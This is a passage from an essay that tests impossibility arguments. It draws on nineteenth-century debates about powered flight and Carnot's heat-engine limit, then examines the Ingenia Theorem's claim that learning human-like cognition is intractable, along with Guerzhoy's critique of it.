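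About ten years later, Hiram Maxim, best known for inventing a machine gun, offered an explanation in *Natural and Artificial Flight*. At Cadiz he had watched gulls stay in one place where the sea wind rose over the fortifications. They had to flap hard as soon as they left it. If the air rises at 2 miles an hour while the wind blows at 10, the air moves up a slope of 1 in 5, so a bird that glides five miles forward for each mile it sinks can hold its height without flapping. Rising air explains the soaring of gulls and eagles well, but albatrosses over the open sea rely more on the wind being slower near the waves than higher up.

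Mather didn't think a builder had to wait for the answer. He thought a screw propeller drives a ship much better than any fish's tail, and that copying a bird's wing made about as much sense as copying a horse to build a steam wagon. He started instead from the requirement that any heavy machine must push air downward hard enough to support its weight.

He considered a machine weighing 600 pounds with 246 square feet of wing, the same ratio of wing area to weight as an Australian crane. Each square foot must then lift about 2.4 pounds. According to his table of wind pressures, that requires a downward current of about 22 miles an hour, and he calculated that producing it would take at least 18 horsepower.

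Meeting the wind with a tilted surface takes much less power. In experiments from New Zealand that Mather cites, a 23-mile-an-hour wind on a surface tilted at 5 degrees gave nearly five times as much lift as backward push. On his machine, that meant 278 pounds of lift and 56 pounds of push. He concluded that the machine could hold its place in such a wind with about 7.5 horsepower. That figure is too low because he allowed only half a horsepower to overcome the push, which would take at least 3.4. The corrected total of about 10.5 is still far below 18 horsepower.

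Mather had found the principle of the aeroplane and was confident that somebody would solve the problem of flight, but he dismissed the approach that later worked. Henson's design of 1842, Stringfellow's model of 1868 and Moy's machine of 1874 all depended on that principle. They had fixed wings and needed a run to gain speed. Mather thought a proper flying machine should first lift itself from the ground, and he joked that stones and fences would soon stop the wheels of Moy's machine when it landed.

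He ended with birds, which he said "completely refute" anyone who calls a successful flying machine impossible. Birds do show that something heavier than air can fly. But flying birds are light, and the magazine's next important contributor used their low weight as evidence against flying machines.

### Le Conte's limit of fifty pounds

Joseph Le Conte was a geologist at the University of California. His article "The Problem of a Flying-Machine" appeared in November 1888, and the reader's reply followed in February 1889. Popular Science Monthly's *Volume 34* contains both. Le Conte's argument has three premises:

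1. No flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds.
2. No machine will match the animal.
3. A flying machine with its engineer weighs at least 300 pounds.

He concluded that a flying machine was impossible. His argument is formally valid when put this way. The greatest weight at which an animal can fly is about 50 pounds. If no machine will match the animal, no machine heavier than that can fly. Any machine that carries its engineer weighs at least 300 pounds, so it cannot fly.

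Le Conte's estimate of the machine's weight was fair, and if anything generous. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot.

The 50-pound limit needs more care, because the heaviest animal that flies may not be the heaviest that could. But Le Conte had a reasonable case for some limit. If a bird doubles in length and keeps its shape, its weight goes up eight times and its wing area only four times. Each square foot of wing then carries twice the load and has to push the air down about 1.4 times as fast. The bird therefore needs about 1.4 times as much power per pound of body weight. A pound of muscle is no more powerful in a larger bird, so at some size a bird of that shape can no longer get off the ground.

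Even so, Le Conte's 50-pound limit was too low. *Quetzalcoatlus*, a pterosaur whose bones were found in Texas in the 1970s, probably weighed several hundred pounds, although estimates vary a lot. If the higher estimates are right, an animal had already flown at the weight Le Conte thought no machine could lift.

Of Le Conte's premises, the one about matching the animal presupposes the natural route. A machine with flapping wings and something like muscles to move them might well do worse than a bird. But his conclusion follows only if every machine does worse, including those that stay up in some other way, and the weight of birds is no evidence about those. In the terms of the previous section, Le Conte drew a conclusion about all routes from a route-specific argument.

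Le Conte's premise that no machine can match an animal would also have ruled out trains and ocean liners. Maxim puts the largest land animals at about 5 tons and the largest locomotives at 60 to 80. The largest sea animal weighs about 75 tons, while an ordinary Atlantic liner weighs 4,000 to 14,000. Maxim explains that an animal has to be all in one piece, so no part of it can rotate continuously and it has to move with legs, fins and wings, while an engineer can use wheels and propellers. Locomotives and steamships were common in 1888, so Le Conte could have tested his premise on them before applying it to flight.

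### A vulture multiplied by twenty

The reader who replied in February 1889 calculated how much power a real bird needs, using a vulture weighing 30 pounds with 24.6 square feet of wing. That is 0.82 square feet per pound, the same as for the vulture in a table Mather had printed.

The calculation can be checked with Mather's wind pressures. Thirty pounds spread over 24.6 square feet is 1.22 pounds per square foot. In Mather's table the pressure is about 0.0049 times the square of the speed in miles an hour, so the air has to move at about 15.7 miles an hour, or 23 feet per second. The energy that the bird gives to the air each second is half the force multiplied by the speed:

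½ × 30 × 23 = 345 foot-pounds per second

One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second, so the vulture needs about 0.6 horsepower. The letter allows for losses and raises this to 0.75.

The letter proposes a 600-pound machine, the weight of twenty vultures. If it also has twenty times the wing area, each square foot carries the same load and the air has to move at the same speed. The power needed is then twenty times as great, or 15 horsepower. The Wright Flyer was similar in weight and power.

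| | Vulture | Machine twenty times as heavy | Wright Flyer, 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 30 lb | 600 lb | about 605 lb empty, 750 lb with pilot |
| Wing area | 24.6 sq ft | 492 sq ft | about 510 sq ft |
| Power | 0.75 hp | 15 hp | about 12 hp |

Some of this agreement is luck, because two differences between the calculation and the Flyer partly cancel. The calculation treats the vulture as if it hovered in still air and pushed a column of air straight down. The Flyer moved forward and kept meeting fresh air, so it needed much less power for lift, but it also needed power to overcome the drag of its struts, wires and pilot.

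Multiplying everything by twenty also avoids the size problem that makes large birds impossible. A vulture enlarged to 600 pounds without changing its shape would have only about 181 square feet of wing and, by the same reasoning, would need about 25 horsepower. A builder can add more wing, although the extra structure has to be strong without being heavy. Even 25 horsepower would be demanding for an engine, but not impossible.

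The letter didn't show that anyone could meet the requirement. Suppose the engineer weighs 150 pounds and the wings and frame 250. That leaves 200 pounds for a 15-horsepower engine with its fuel, or about 13 pounds per horsepower. In the conclusion of *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), the American civil engineer Octave Chanute puts the lightest steam engines in use in 1890 at 60 pounds per horsepower. At that rate, a 15-horsepower engine would weigh 900 pounds, one and a half times what the whole machine was meant to weigh. The letter had answered the claim that no heavy machine could fly, but engine weight per horsepower remained a practical obstacle, which people could measure from year to year.

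### What Langley's experiments changed

Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, measured the forces on flat plates by mounting them on a long rotating arm. Chanute reports that Langley sustained up to 209 pounds per horsepower with the plates tilted at 2 degrees. The plates had no frame or car. Complete flying models by other experimenters sustained between 72 and 110 pounds per horsepower.

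Le Conte partly retracted his argument in 1894, after these experiments. He now accepted that a machine can separate lifting from propelling. A bird's flapping wing does both with the same stroke, so the muscles have to work against the bird's weight. A fixed wing supports the weight without moving relative to the machine, and the engine only has to overcome the air's resistance. For a flat plate, Chanute gives the part of that resistance due to lifting as the weight multiplied by the tangent of the angle of tilt. For 600 pounds at 2 degrees, that is 21 pounds, before adding the resistance of the frame.

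Keeping the wing still also saves weight. Chanute estimated that flapping wings and fixed ones could both sustain about 100 pounds per horsepower. But flapping reverses the strain on the frame at every stroke, so a flapping machine has to be much stronger. He thought the frame and passenger would take up three-quarters of its weight, compared with half for a fixed-wing machine. Multiplying the weight sustained per horsepower by the share left for the engine gives the heaviest engine that each design could use:

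| Way of staying up | Pounds sustained per hp | Share left for the engine and fuel | Heaviest usable engine, in pounds per hp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting screws | 45 | 1/3 | 15 |
| Flapping wings | 100 | 1/4 | 25 |
| Fixed wings | 100 | 1/2 | 50 |

By these estimates, a fixed-wing machine could fly with an engine twice as heavy as the heaviest a flapping-wing machine could use. Chanute called the shares mere estimates and said taking off would need extra power, so he hoped for engines of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower.

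Le Conte also conceded that a machine can burn fuel faster than an animal can. A bird might get more work than an engine out of each pound of fuel and still produce less power, because it can only eat and breathe so fast. Maxim thought birds got 10 to 15 times as much work out of the carbon they consumed as the best steam engines did. Modern measurements put the advantage far lower, but even a ratio that large wouldn't have ruled out a flying machine, because the important quantity for getting off the ground is power per pound of engine. Anyone who says that no machine will match the animal has to specify whether they mean work per pound of fuel or power per pound of engine.

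Le Conte kept some of his doubts. The two concessions were only about getting enough lift from an engine, and they left open whether a machine could take off, stay upright in gusts and land safely. A reader in 1894 could accept both concessions and still seriously doubt that a practical machine would follow.

Langley's next success did not refute the original argument either. In May 1896 his unmanned steam-driven model made two flights over the Potomac. The Science Bookstore quotes an eyewitness who said that the model weighed about 25 pounds and had no gas or other help in lifting it. That weight is half of Le Conte's limit for an animal. The flights showed that an engine and fixed wings could keep something in the air, but nobody had yet flown a machine heavy enough to contradict Le Conte.

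The Wrights flew on 17 December 1903. In a telegram to his father, quoted in *The Achievement of Flight*, Orville Wright reported four flights from level ground against a 21-mile-an-hour wind, at an average airspeed of 31 miles an hour. He gave the longest flight as 57 seconds, but it lasted 59.

### The engine as a clock

Le Conte was wrong about whether people could fly, but an investor would also have wanted to know when they would. In May 1853 a reader who signed himself "A Subscriber" had already suggested in Scientific American's *Flying* that naturalists measure how much power birds have for their weight, so that engineers could compare any proposed machine with the bird before building it. He was sure that a machine with a lower ratio "must inevitably fail to sustain itself in the air". The editor liked the idea and added that the fuel supply would matter as well as the power.

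Daniel Kokotajlo arrived at the same measure in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He guessed that people had first flown soon after their engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, then had an assistant collect figures for historical engines. A graph of the figures shows that engines improved steadily and that people first flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but that progress in engines determined the decade in which it was invented.

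Kokotajlo made the guess before he had the data, which counts in his favour. But he acknowledges that the data are rough. His assistant couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, and much of the steam data gives the weight of a whole locomotive. The figure for muscle comes from a single species. Kokotajlo argues that the graph would look much the same even if the average bird were twice or half as powerful.

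Contemporary figures give a less tidy picture. The table uses pounds per horsepower, so lower is better.

| Source of power | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Henri Giffard's airship engine, 1852 | 154 |
| Small steam engine on show in London, 1868 | 16 |
| Lightest steam engines in use, 1890 | 60 |
| Lawrence Hargrave's steam engine, by 1894 | 10.7 |
| Maxim's steam engine with its condenser, by 1894 | 8 |
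| Wright engine, 1903 | about 15 |
| Engine of Langley's full-size machine, 1903 | about 4 |
| Bird muscle in ordinary flight | 20 |
| Bird muscle for a short time when rising | 5 or 6 |

The figure for Giffard comes from a later survey that Today in Science History reproduces. His engine gave 3 horsepower and weighed 462 pounds with its fittings, according to that survey. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* describes the engine of 1868. The figures for the birds, the engines of 1890, and the engines of Hargrave and Maxim come from Chanute.

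The date when engines matched birds in power for their weight depends on which bird figure the assessor uses. A small exhibition engine may have reached the figure for ordinary flight in 1868, and larger engines certainly had by 1894, but even the Wrights' own engine never reached the figure for rising. The comparison places powered flight in the right half-century, and perhaps the right couple of decades, but it would have been hard to use it in 1880 to choose between 1890 and 1910.

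The Subscriber was also wrong to treat the ratio as a strict minimum. According to Kokotajlo, human muscles at their best have roughly a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscles. Yet in 1979 Bryan Allen pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel on well under half a horsepower. The aircraft had about as much wing area as the Wright Flyer and weighed only around 70 pounds without him. Its builders used plastic film and carbon-fibre tubes, which nobody had in 1903. A bird's ratio is therefore a useful guide to how good an engine is likely to have to be with the materials of the time, but it isn't a minimum for every design.

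### Balance and steering

People trying to fly around 1900 often thought the engine was no longer the main problem. In 1894, Chanute listed ten problems of flight. He wrote that the motor had "justly been considered" the most important and difficult, but that recent steam engines seemed light enough to make a beginning. He now ranked equilibrium first, because a lack of it had caused almost every practical failure he had studied. A bird keeps its balance in gusts by instinct, constantly shifting its weight, and nobody had a machine that could do the same.

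Wilbur Wright took the same view in 1901, when he told engineers in Chicago that balance and steering were the main unsolved problem. He thought the problems of wings and engines were already well on the way to being solved. Otto Lilienthal, who had made about two thousand glides in Germany, had died in 1896 after losing control in the air, which an engine wouldn't have prevented.

Maxim accidentally tested how far power could get without control. He had started working on flying machines in the 1870s, and recalls in *Artificial and Natural Flight* that in his early designs the engine was "always too heavy". By 1894 he had solved this problem. His machine weighed about 7,000 pounds before adding water, fuel and crew, and its engines could produce about 360 horsepower. He ran it along 1,800 feet of railway track, and at high speed all four wheels left the rails. In July 1894 it pulled upward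 so hard that it broke the guard rails meant to hold it down, and Maxim had to shut off the steam.

Even counting the weight of water, fuel and crew, Maxim's machine had nearly three times as much power for its weight as the Wright Flyer, and it had plenty of lift. But Maxim had never flown it freely. He expected little trouble with steering, and wrote that controlling such a machine would "certainly not be more difficult" than controlling a submerged torpedo. He planned to use a gyroscope for up-and-down steering and to turn by running one propeller faster than the other. His track gave him only a few seconds of clear running at a time, too little to test whether this would work.

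Langley's full-size machine weighed about as much as the Flyer with its pilot, and its engine produced about 52 horsepower, more than four times as much as the Wrights'. It fell into the Potomac twice in the autumn of 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. These failures are weaker evidence for the importance of balance than they first appear, because the machine may never have stayed intact long enough to test its steering. Langley blamed the launching gear, and others thought the frame was too weak.

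The Wrights worked on control first. Between 1899 and 1902 they flew kites and gliders, learned to keep them level by twisting the wings, and added a movable rudder. They also tested about two hundred small wing shapes in a wind tunnel after finding that the published figures for lift didn't match their gliders' performance. They needed an engine only after this work, and when no manufacturer would supply a suitable one, their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built it in about six weeks. The engine was mediocre for its day, but it was good enough because the rest of the machine worked.

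### What set the date

Calculating what earlier engines would have weighed in the Flyer shows when power stopped being the obstacle. The Flyer needed about 12 horsepower. At the 154 pounds per horsepower of Giffard's 1852 engine, its engine would have weighed about 1,850 pounds, too much for the Flyer to take off however well the pilot could steer. At the 60 pounds per horsepower of 1890, it would have weighed 720 pounds, nearly as much as the whole Flyer with its pilot. At Hargrave's 10.7, it would have weighed about 130 pounds, less than the engine the Wrights used.

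Hargrave's engine was very small and Maxim's very large, and a steam engine also has to carry water, so a medium-sized engine might have been heavier than either figure suggests. But the Flyer's longest flight that day lasted less than a minute, so a steam engine wouldn't have needed much water. It seems likely that a good workshop could have built a light enough engine by about 1895, but that nobody could have balanced the machine until about 1902.

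Both readings are right, but about different years. For most of the nineteenth century the engine was the obstacle, and Kokotajlo is right that studying birds more closely would not have produced an aeroplane in 1860. For roughly the last eight years before 1903, the obstacle was control. His claim that the engine determined the decade in which flight arrived is nearly correct, but an investor who had backed Maxim in 1894 because of his engine would have lost the money.

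Kokotajlo answers that more power makes it easier to find a design that works, so somebody would have flown eventually even without the Wrights. With an engine a hundred times as powerful for its weight, he thinks a crude frame with a rotor at each tip would work. That may well be enough to lift the frame, but small drones with several rotors use electronic sensors to correct their balance many times a second. Their designers had plenty of power and still had to solve the control problem, which they did in a different way, using parts that nobody had in 1903.

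The Wrights flew before engineers had an accepted theory of how a wing produces lift. Their machine, like the ammonia catalyst, shows that builders do not always have to wait for a theory.

One case is weak support for a general rule such as "people succeed soon after their machines match the natural example in the most important quantity". Engines, wings, materials and experience with gliders all improved in the same few decades, so almost any of them would appear to reach the necessary level shortly before 1903, and it is easier to pick out the important one afterwards. The failures are more informative than the date, because Maxim had power without control and Lilienthal had some control but no power. Kokotajlo would like someone to study other attempts to build things with an obvious counterpart in nature, to find out whether flight was typical.

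## Testing a claim that no route can work

A sceptic who says that no route can work needs a *route-independent limit*, one that applies to every possible route. Physics has a few such limits, and the best-known one rules out perpetual motion.

Inventors have proposed perpetual-motion machines that use shifting weights, magnets or siphons to do useful work for ever without fuel. A machine that runs in cycles returns to its starting state at the end of each one, so it can't be using up a hidden store of energy. If it still gave out more energy than it took in, it would be creating energy, which nobody has ever observed. An examiner can therefore reject the machine without looking inside it. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining such machines, about seventy years before physicists stated the conservation of energy as a general law.

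### The best possible heat engine

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the maximum amount of work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on these two temperatures. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that can become work is 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot), with temperatures in kelvins. An engine working between 450 K (177 °C) and 300 K (27 °C) can turn at most 1 − 300/450, or one third, of its heat into work.

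To see why, consider an ideal engine at the limit, which takes 900 joules from the hot side, does 300 joules of work and gives off 600 joules to the cold side. It is reversible, so 300 joules of work can drive it backwards, taking 600 joules from the cold side and delivering 900 to the hot side. Now suppose an inventor's engine gets 400 joules of work from the same 900 and gives off only 500. If 300 of those 400 joules drive the ideal engine backwards, the hot side gets all its heat back, the cold side gains 500 joules and loses 600, and 100 joules of work are left over. Together, the two engines turn heat from the cold side into work and change nothing else, so a ship could run on the heat of the sea. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, so the inventor's engine can't exist.

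The calculation doesn't depend on steam, pistons or any other part of the inventor's engine. Carnot wrongly thought heat was an indestructible fluid, but his limit still held after later physicists corrected the theory.

Carnot's limit applies only to heat engines, which are one way of getting work from fuel. Muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy it uses into work and gives off heat at about 310 K. A heat engine with the same efficiency and exhaust temperature would need a heat source of at least 310 ÷ 0.75 = 413 K, or 140 °C, and no muscle gets that hot. A physicist could therefore conclude that muscle is not a heat engine without knowing anything about its proteins.

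### Four tests

An assessor who meets a claim that something is impossible can ask four questions, in this order:

1. Does the premise cover every route, or only one?
2. Would the argument also forbid the natural example?
3. Does it concern the worst case, or the case that matters?
4. Does it forbid the capability, or only perfect performance?

Le Conte's fifty-pound limit on flying animals fails the first test, because it was evidence only about machines that fly as animals do.

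The second test can show that an argument is wrong before anyone has found the mistake in it. For example, an argument that machines can't fly must be wrong if it would also rule out bird flight. A sceptic can respond by pointing to a relevant feature that birds have and the machine lacks. The assessor should then ask whether a machine could have that feature too.

The third test matters most for arguments from computer science, where a proof that a problem is hard usually means that no fast method solves *every* case of it. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved this kind of result for a toy model of protein folding, in which a chain of only two kinds of amino acid lies on a grid. Their proof means there is almost certainly no fast method for finding the best shape of every such chain. Yet real proteins fold quickly, and AlphaFold predicts many of their shapes well. Evolution has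 probably favoured chains that fold easily, so the hardest chains in the model needn't resemble the ones in cells.

The halting problem is an example of the fourth test. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, but programmers have tools that prove that many particular programs stop. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of theorems about what AI systems can't do, and found that some are too specific or have unstated assumptions that limit their use. They concluded that the theorems about the limits of deduction, such as Turing's, rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. A weaker guarantee may still be possible, and is often enough.

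### Dr Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that using machine learning to create systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they don't deny that a thinking machine is possible in principle, but they argue that nobody can make one with a realistic amount of time and data. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

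They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build such a system from examples of human behaviour. Each example is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it. A situation is a string of up to *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. Dr Ingenia can draw as many pairs as time allows from a distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each pair. The data contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia can use any present or future learning method.

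The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a roughly human way. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*(*s*) the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia succeeds if

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*(*s*)] ≥ |*B*(*s*)|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where the vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set. The fraction is the score that random guessing would get, and ε(*n*) is the margin above it. The learning method doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability of at least δ(*n*). Both ε and δ must be *non-negligible*, which means that for some fixed power *d* they are at least 1/*n*^*d* once *n* is large enough.

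This is an extremely low bar. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 10 of them in each situation. Random guessing then matches a person 1 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the required margin over guessing is one in 10,000, so a program that acts like a person 1.01 per cent of the time would pass.

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It states that this learning problem is *intractable*, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. For example, when *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2^*n* steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

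More exactly, they claim the problem is *NP-hard*. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check, including many that people have worked on for decades without finding one. Nearly all computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that none exists, which is reasonable.

### How the proof runs

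The proof starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone draws examples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* digits and *y* is 0 or 1. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold, and the problem is to decide which. Either an efficient program no longer than *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program of that length does better than a coin toss by more than a negligible margin.

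Perfect-vs-Chance is hard even though the two possibilities are so far apart, because the sampler sees only examples, and the perfect program, if it exists, is one among a vast number of others. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, which had long been an open question. Van Rooij and colleagues take the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance from that work.

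They then argue by contradiction. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method, *M*. Here is how to use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give *M* the examples, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour. There are only two behaviours, so guessing scores one half.
2. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
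4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, *M* has a fair chance on each run of finding one that beats guessing. Even if that chance is only 1 in 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If no short program beats guessing, *M* can't find one however often it runs. The procedure is therefore fast and nearly always right. This contradicts the result that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so *M* can't exist.

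### Examples of behaviour are one source of information

The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues covers every learning method, but only for search guided by examples of human behaviour. Dr Ingenia's only source of information is samples of what people do. The theorem does not cover routes that use something else. Someone copying a brain would use scans of its neurons, and someone rerunning evolution would score creatures on survival. Someone who understood how people think could write the program directly.

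That route matters because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. A sound proof that it can't work would make many current projects much less likely to succeed. But those projects don't rely on examples alone. Engineers also train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems, which gives the models information that wasn't in anyone's recorded behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building a mind in pieces would not get around the theorem. If engineers could quickly model separate abilities and quickly join the models together, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out. Their argument works only if the theorem applies to the whole.

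The target is also narrower than human-level ability. Dr Ingenia has to reproduce what people would do, but most people who want a thinking machine want it to do certain jobs well. A machine could be an excellent chemist and still behave unlike any human chemist, just as a machine that thinks might lose Turing's imitation game.

### The child as a natural example

Children start out unable to speak or reason and develop adult cognition in about twenty years. They learn from far less data than a language model does, and a resting brain runs on roughly 20 watts. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, then a child's brain carries out a learning method that works. Dr Ingenia may use any method, which would seem to include that one.

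A defender could answer that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has given newborns brains already suited to learning language and dealing with other people. That is probably true, but a defender who says so concedes that learning to behave like a human is feasible with the right starting point, and Dr Ingenia's problem doesn't exclude methods with that starting point.

Another possible answer is that children ask questions, try things and get corrected, rather than passively collecting examples. This means the child is not quite a counterexample to the theorem as stated. But the difference doesn't help much against the engineers, because a machine can ask questions and try things too.

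People might take centuries to discover how children learn, or might never do so. But the theorem was supposed to hold even for an engineer who already has the method, and that is very hard to believe about human behaviour, since children learn it.

### Arbitrary behaviour and human behaviour

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof goes wrong by giving *D* two meanings. In the description of Dr Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof, *M* has to learn from the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any distribution.

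A method might learn human behaviour well and fail completely on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. The four-step procedure would then give wrong answers, without any contradiction. The proof therefore needs *M* to work on every distribution. Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix does require the method to learn "regardless of the distribution", and he accepts that the proof can then work. But it becomes a proof about learning arbitrary functions from examples, and theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

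Cryptographic hash functions show that a process can be easy to run but hard to learn from examples. A hash function quickly turns a message into a string of digits that looks random, and its designers try to make sure that nobody can find a pattern. A learner could study a million messages and their hashes and still be unable to predict the hash of the next message. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this hard to learn.

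The proof uses no facts about people, so Guerzhoy also tries it with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled pictures, in place of "human behaviour". The same reasoning would show that learning to label them is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. He then gives an even simpler task that is obviously learnable but that the proof would also rule out, deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

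He compares the mistake to one about *satisfiability*, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. The general problem is NP-hard, but there is a fast method for formulas whose clauses each have at most two variables. So we can't conclude that a particular formula is hard to solve just because the general problem is. Likewise, human behaviour is one particular distribution with a lot of structure, and we can't determine how hard it is to learn from the hardness of learning *every* distribution.

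This difficulty is common in learning theory. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness (2025)* explains that statistical problems are inherently about average cases, which makes it difficult to prove them hard from the usual worst-case assumptions.

Van Rooij and colleagues say the idealised conditions give a lower bound on difficulty, so if the problem is intractable for Dr Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data. Clean data and a low pass mark make the task easier. But requiring the method to work on arbitrary distributions makes it harder, possibly much harder, so the comparison with real engineers no longer holds.

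The length limit raises a similar problem, which Guerzhoy doesn't discuss. The second possibility in Perfect-vs-Chance covers only programs no longer than *k*, and the proof sets Dr Ingenia's limit *K* equal to *k*. A method that is allowed much longer programs might beat guessing even when no short program can, so the procedure's answer would no longer be reliable. Engineers often train networks far larger than they think the task needs.

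### Whether someone could repair the proof

Guerzhoy argues that anyone who wants to prove that machines can't learn human cognition faces serious barriers. He doesn't claim that machines can learn it, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

One problem is that a mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of human behaviour, and there isn't one. Van Rooij and colleagues restrict *D* to distributions that a fast program can sample from, and Guerzhoy reports that they treat this restriction as significant. But the restriction excludes very little, because a fast program can easily produce ungrammatical nonsense that no person would write, or illegal chess moves that no player would make.

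A sceptic could instead try to show that human behaviour contains something unlearnable. People can follow a procedure with pen and paper, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is limited. If they write down the intermediate steps and those steps are in the data, the learner's task may become much easier. The data might even include a computer program for the same algorithm.

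The sceptic could leave out the intermediate steps, but then the unlearnable behaviour may be irrelevant to human cognition. Suppose someone encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a random key used only once, and keeps the pad secret. Neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the encrypted text, so a machine's failure to predict it isn't evidence about whether the machine can think like a human. To repair the proof this way, the sceptic has to find behaviour that is both unlearnable and part of what people mean by human cognition.

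The last barrier is that every learning system has *inductive biases*, built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The "no free lunch" theorems state that if all possible learning problems are equally likely, every method does equally well on average. But real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small features anywhere in a picture, learn well from photographs because objects look much the same wherever they appear. A proof that human behaviour cannot feasibly be learned would have to show that no available bias suits it. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a suitable bias, but says that nobody has proved this.

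### An impossibility with a very low bar

Many impossibility results rule out only perfect solutions. The Ingenia Theorem goes further, because Dr Ingenia needs only a program that does slightly better than guessing. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out much more than a perfect imitation of a person.

Such a claim is easy to compare with experience. Suppose a language model has to choose the next word from 50,000 possibilities, 50 of which a person might plausibly write. Guessing at random would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time. Current models do far better than that at writing ordinary prose, which is a human behaviour.

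Success at any particular size doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem is about what happens as *n* grows. But this also makes the theorem much less useful in practice, since a result about growth doesn't by itself give the size at which a problem becomes unmanageable. That size might be smaller than a conversation or larger than anything a person meets in a lifetime, and only measurements or a more detailed calculation could show which.

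Van Rooij and colleagues go further and claim that existing systems fail to capture human behaviour even approximately and are "wrong in exponentially many situations". Even if the second part is true, it doesn't establish the first. For example, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 binary digits, so a program that was right about 99 per cent of them would still be wrong about more than 10^28.

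### The authors' defence

Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to object that AI systems already seem quite human. They answer that any system people have built came from a fast procedure, or from a slow one stopped early, so it can't have solved an intractable problem. They call such systems "decoys". A decoy can be impressive in casual use, but careful tests will show that it behaves very differently from a person. They cite studies in which apparently human-like models failed more rigorous tests, and they think the theorem predicts this cycle of claims and debunkings.

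The studies may be good evidence about the models the researchers tested. But an engineer who expects AI to improve gradually would also predict that today's systems will fail some difficult tests. These failures can't show that the next system will fail the same tests unless the theorem applies to human behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

They also make a more modest argument against people who say that AGI is inevitable. To say that a search is bound to succeed, they argue, someone must have a fast procedure that provably finds what they are looking for. They are right that nobody has such a proof, but hardly any successful invention would have met that standard beforehand. The Wrights had no proof that they would find a workable way to steer. An assessor can reject the word "inevitable" and still give the route a good chance.

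In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They treat the theorem as established and draw the same two conclusions from it, that creating AGI through machine learning would take astronomical resources and that any system built in the short term is a decoy. They write, "Sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI." They don't answer Guerzhoy's objection.

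The article's wording became more cautious before publication. In a preprint, van Rooij and Guest wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way. In the journal they wrote "cannot realistically", and limited the claim to reliable approximation across all domains. They had also predicted that machine learning would never produce a tractable account of general abilities such as reasoning, but in the journal they wrote that there is "no good reason to believe" it will. This is easier to defend, but it is a judgement about the evidence and no longer sounds like the consequence of a theorem.

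The two sides therefore agree on more of the mathematics than the strong language suggests. Guerzhoy doesn't dispute Hirahara's result or the claim that no fast method can learn from every distribution. He disputes the step from these to a conclusion about human behaviour, and he has the better argument there. Until somebody justifies that step, the theorem should hardly change an assessor's estimate, even for the one route it addresses.

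### Penrose and the physics of the brain

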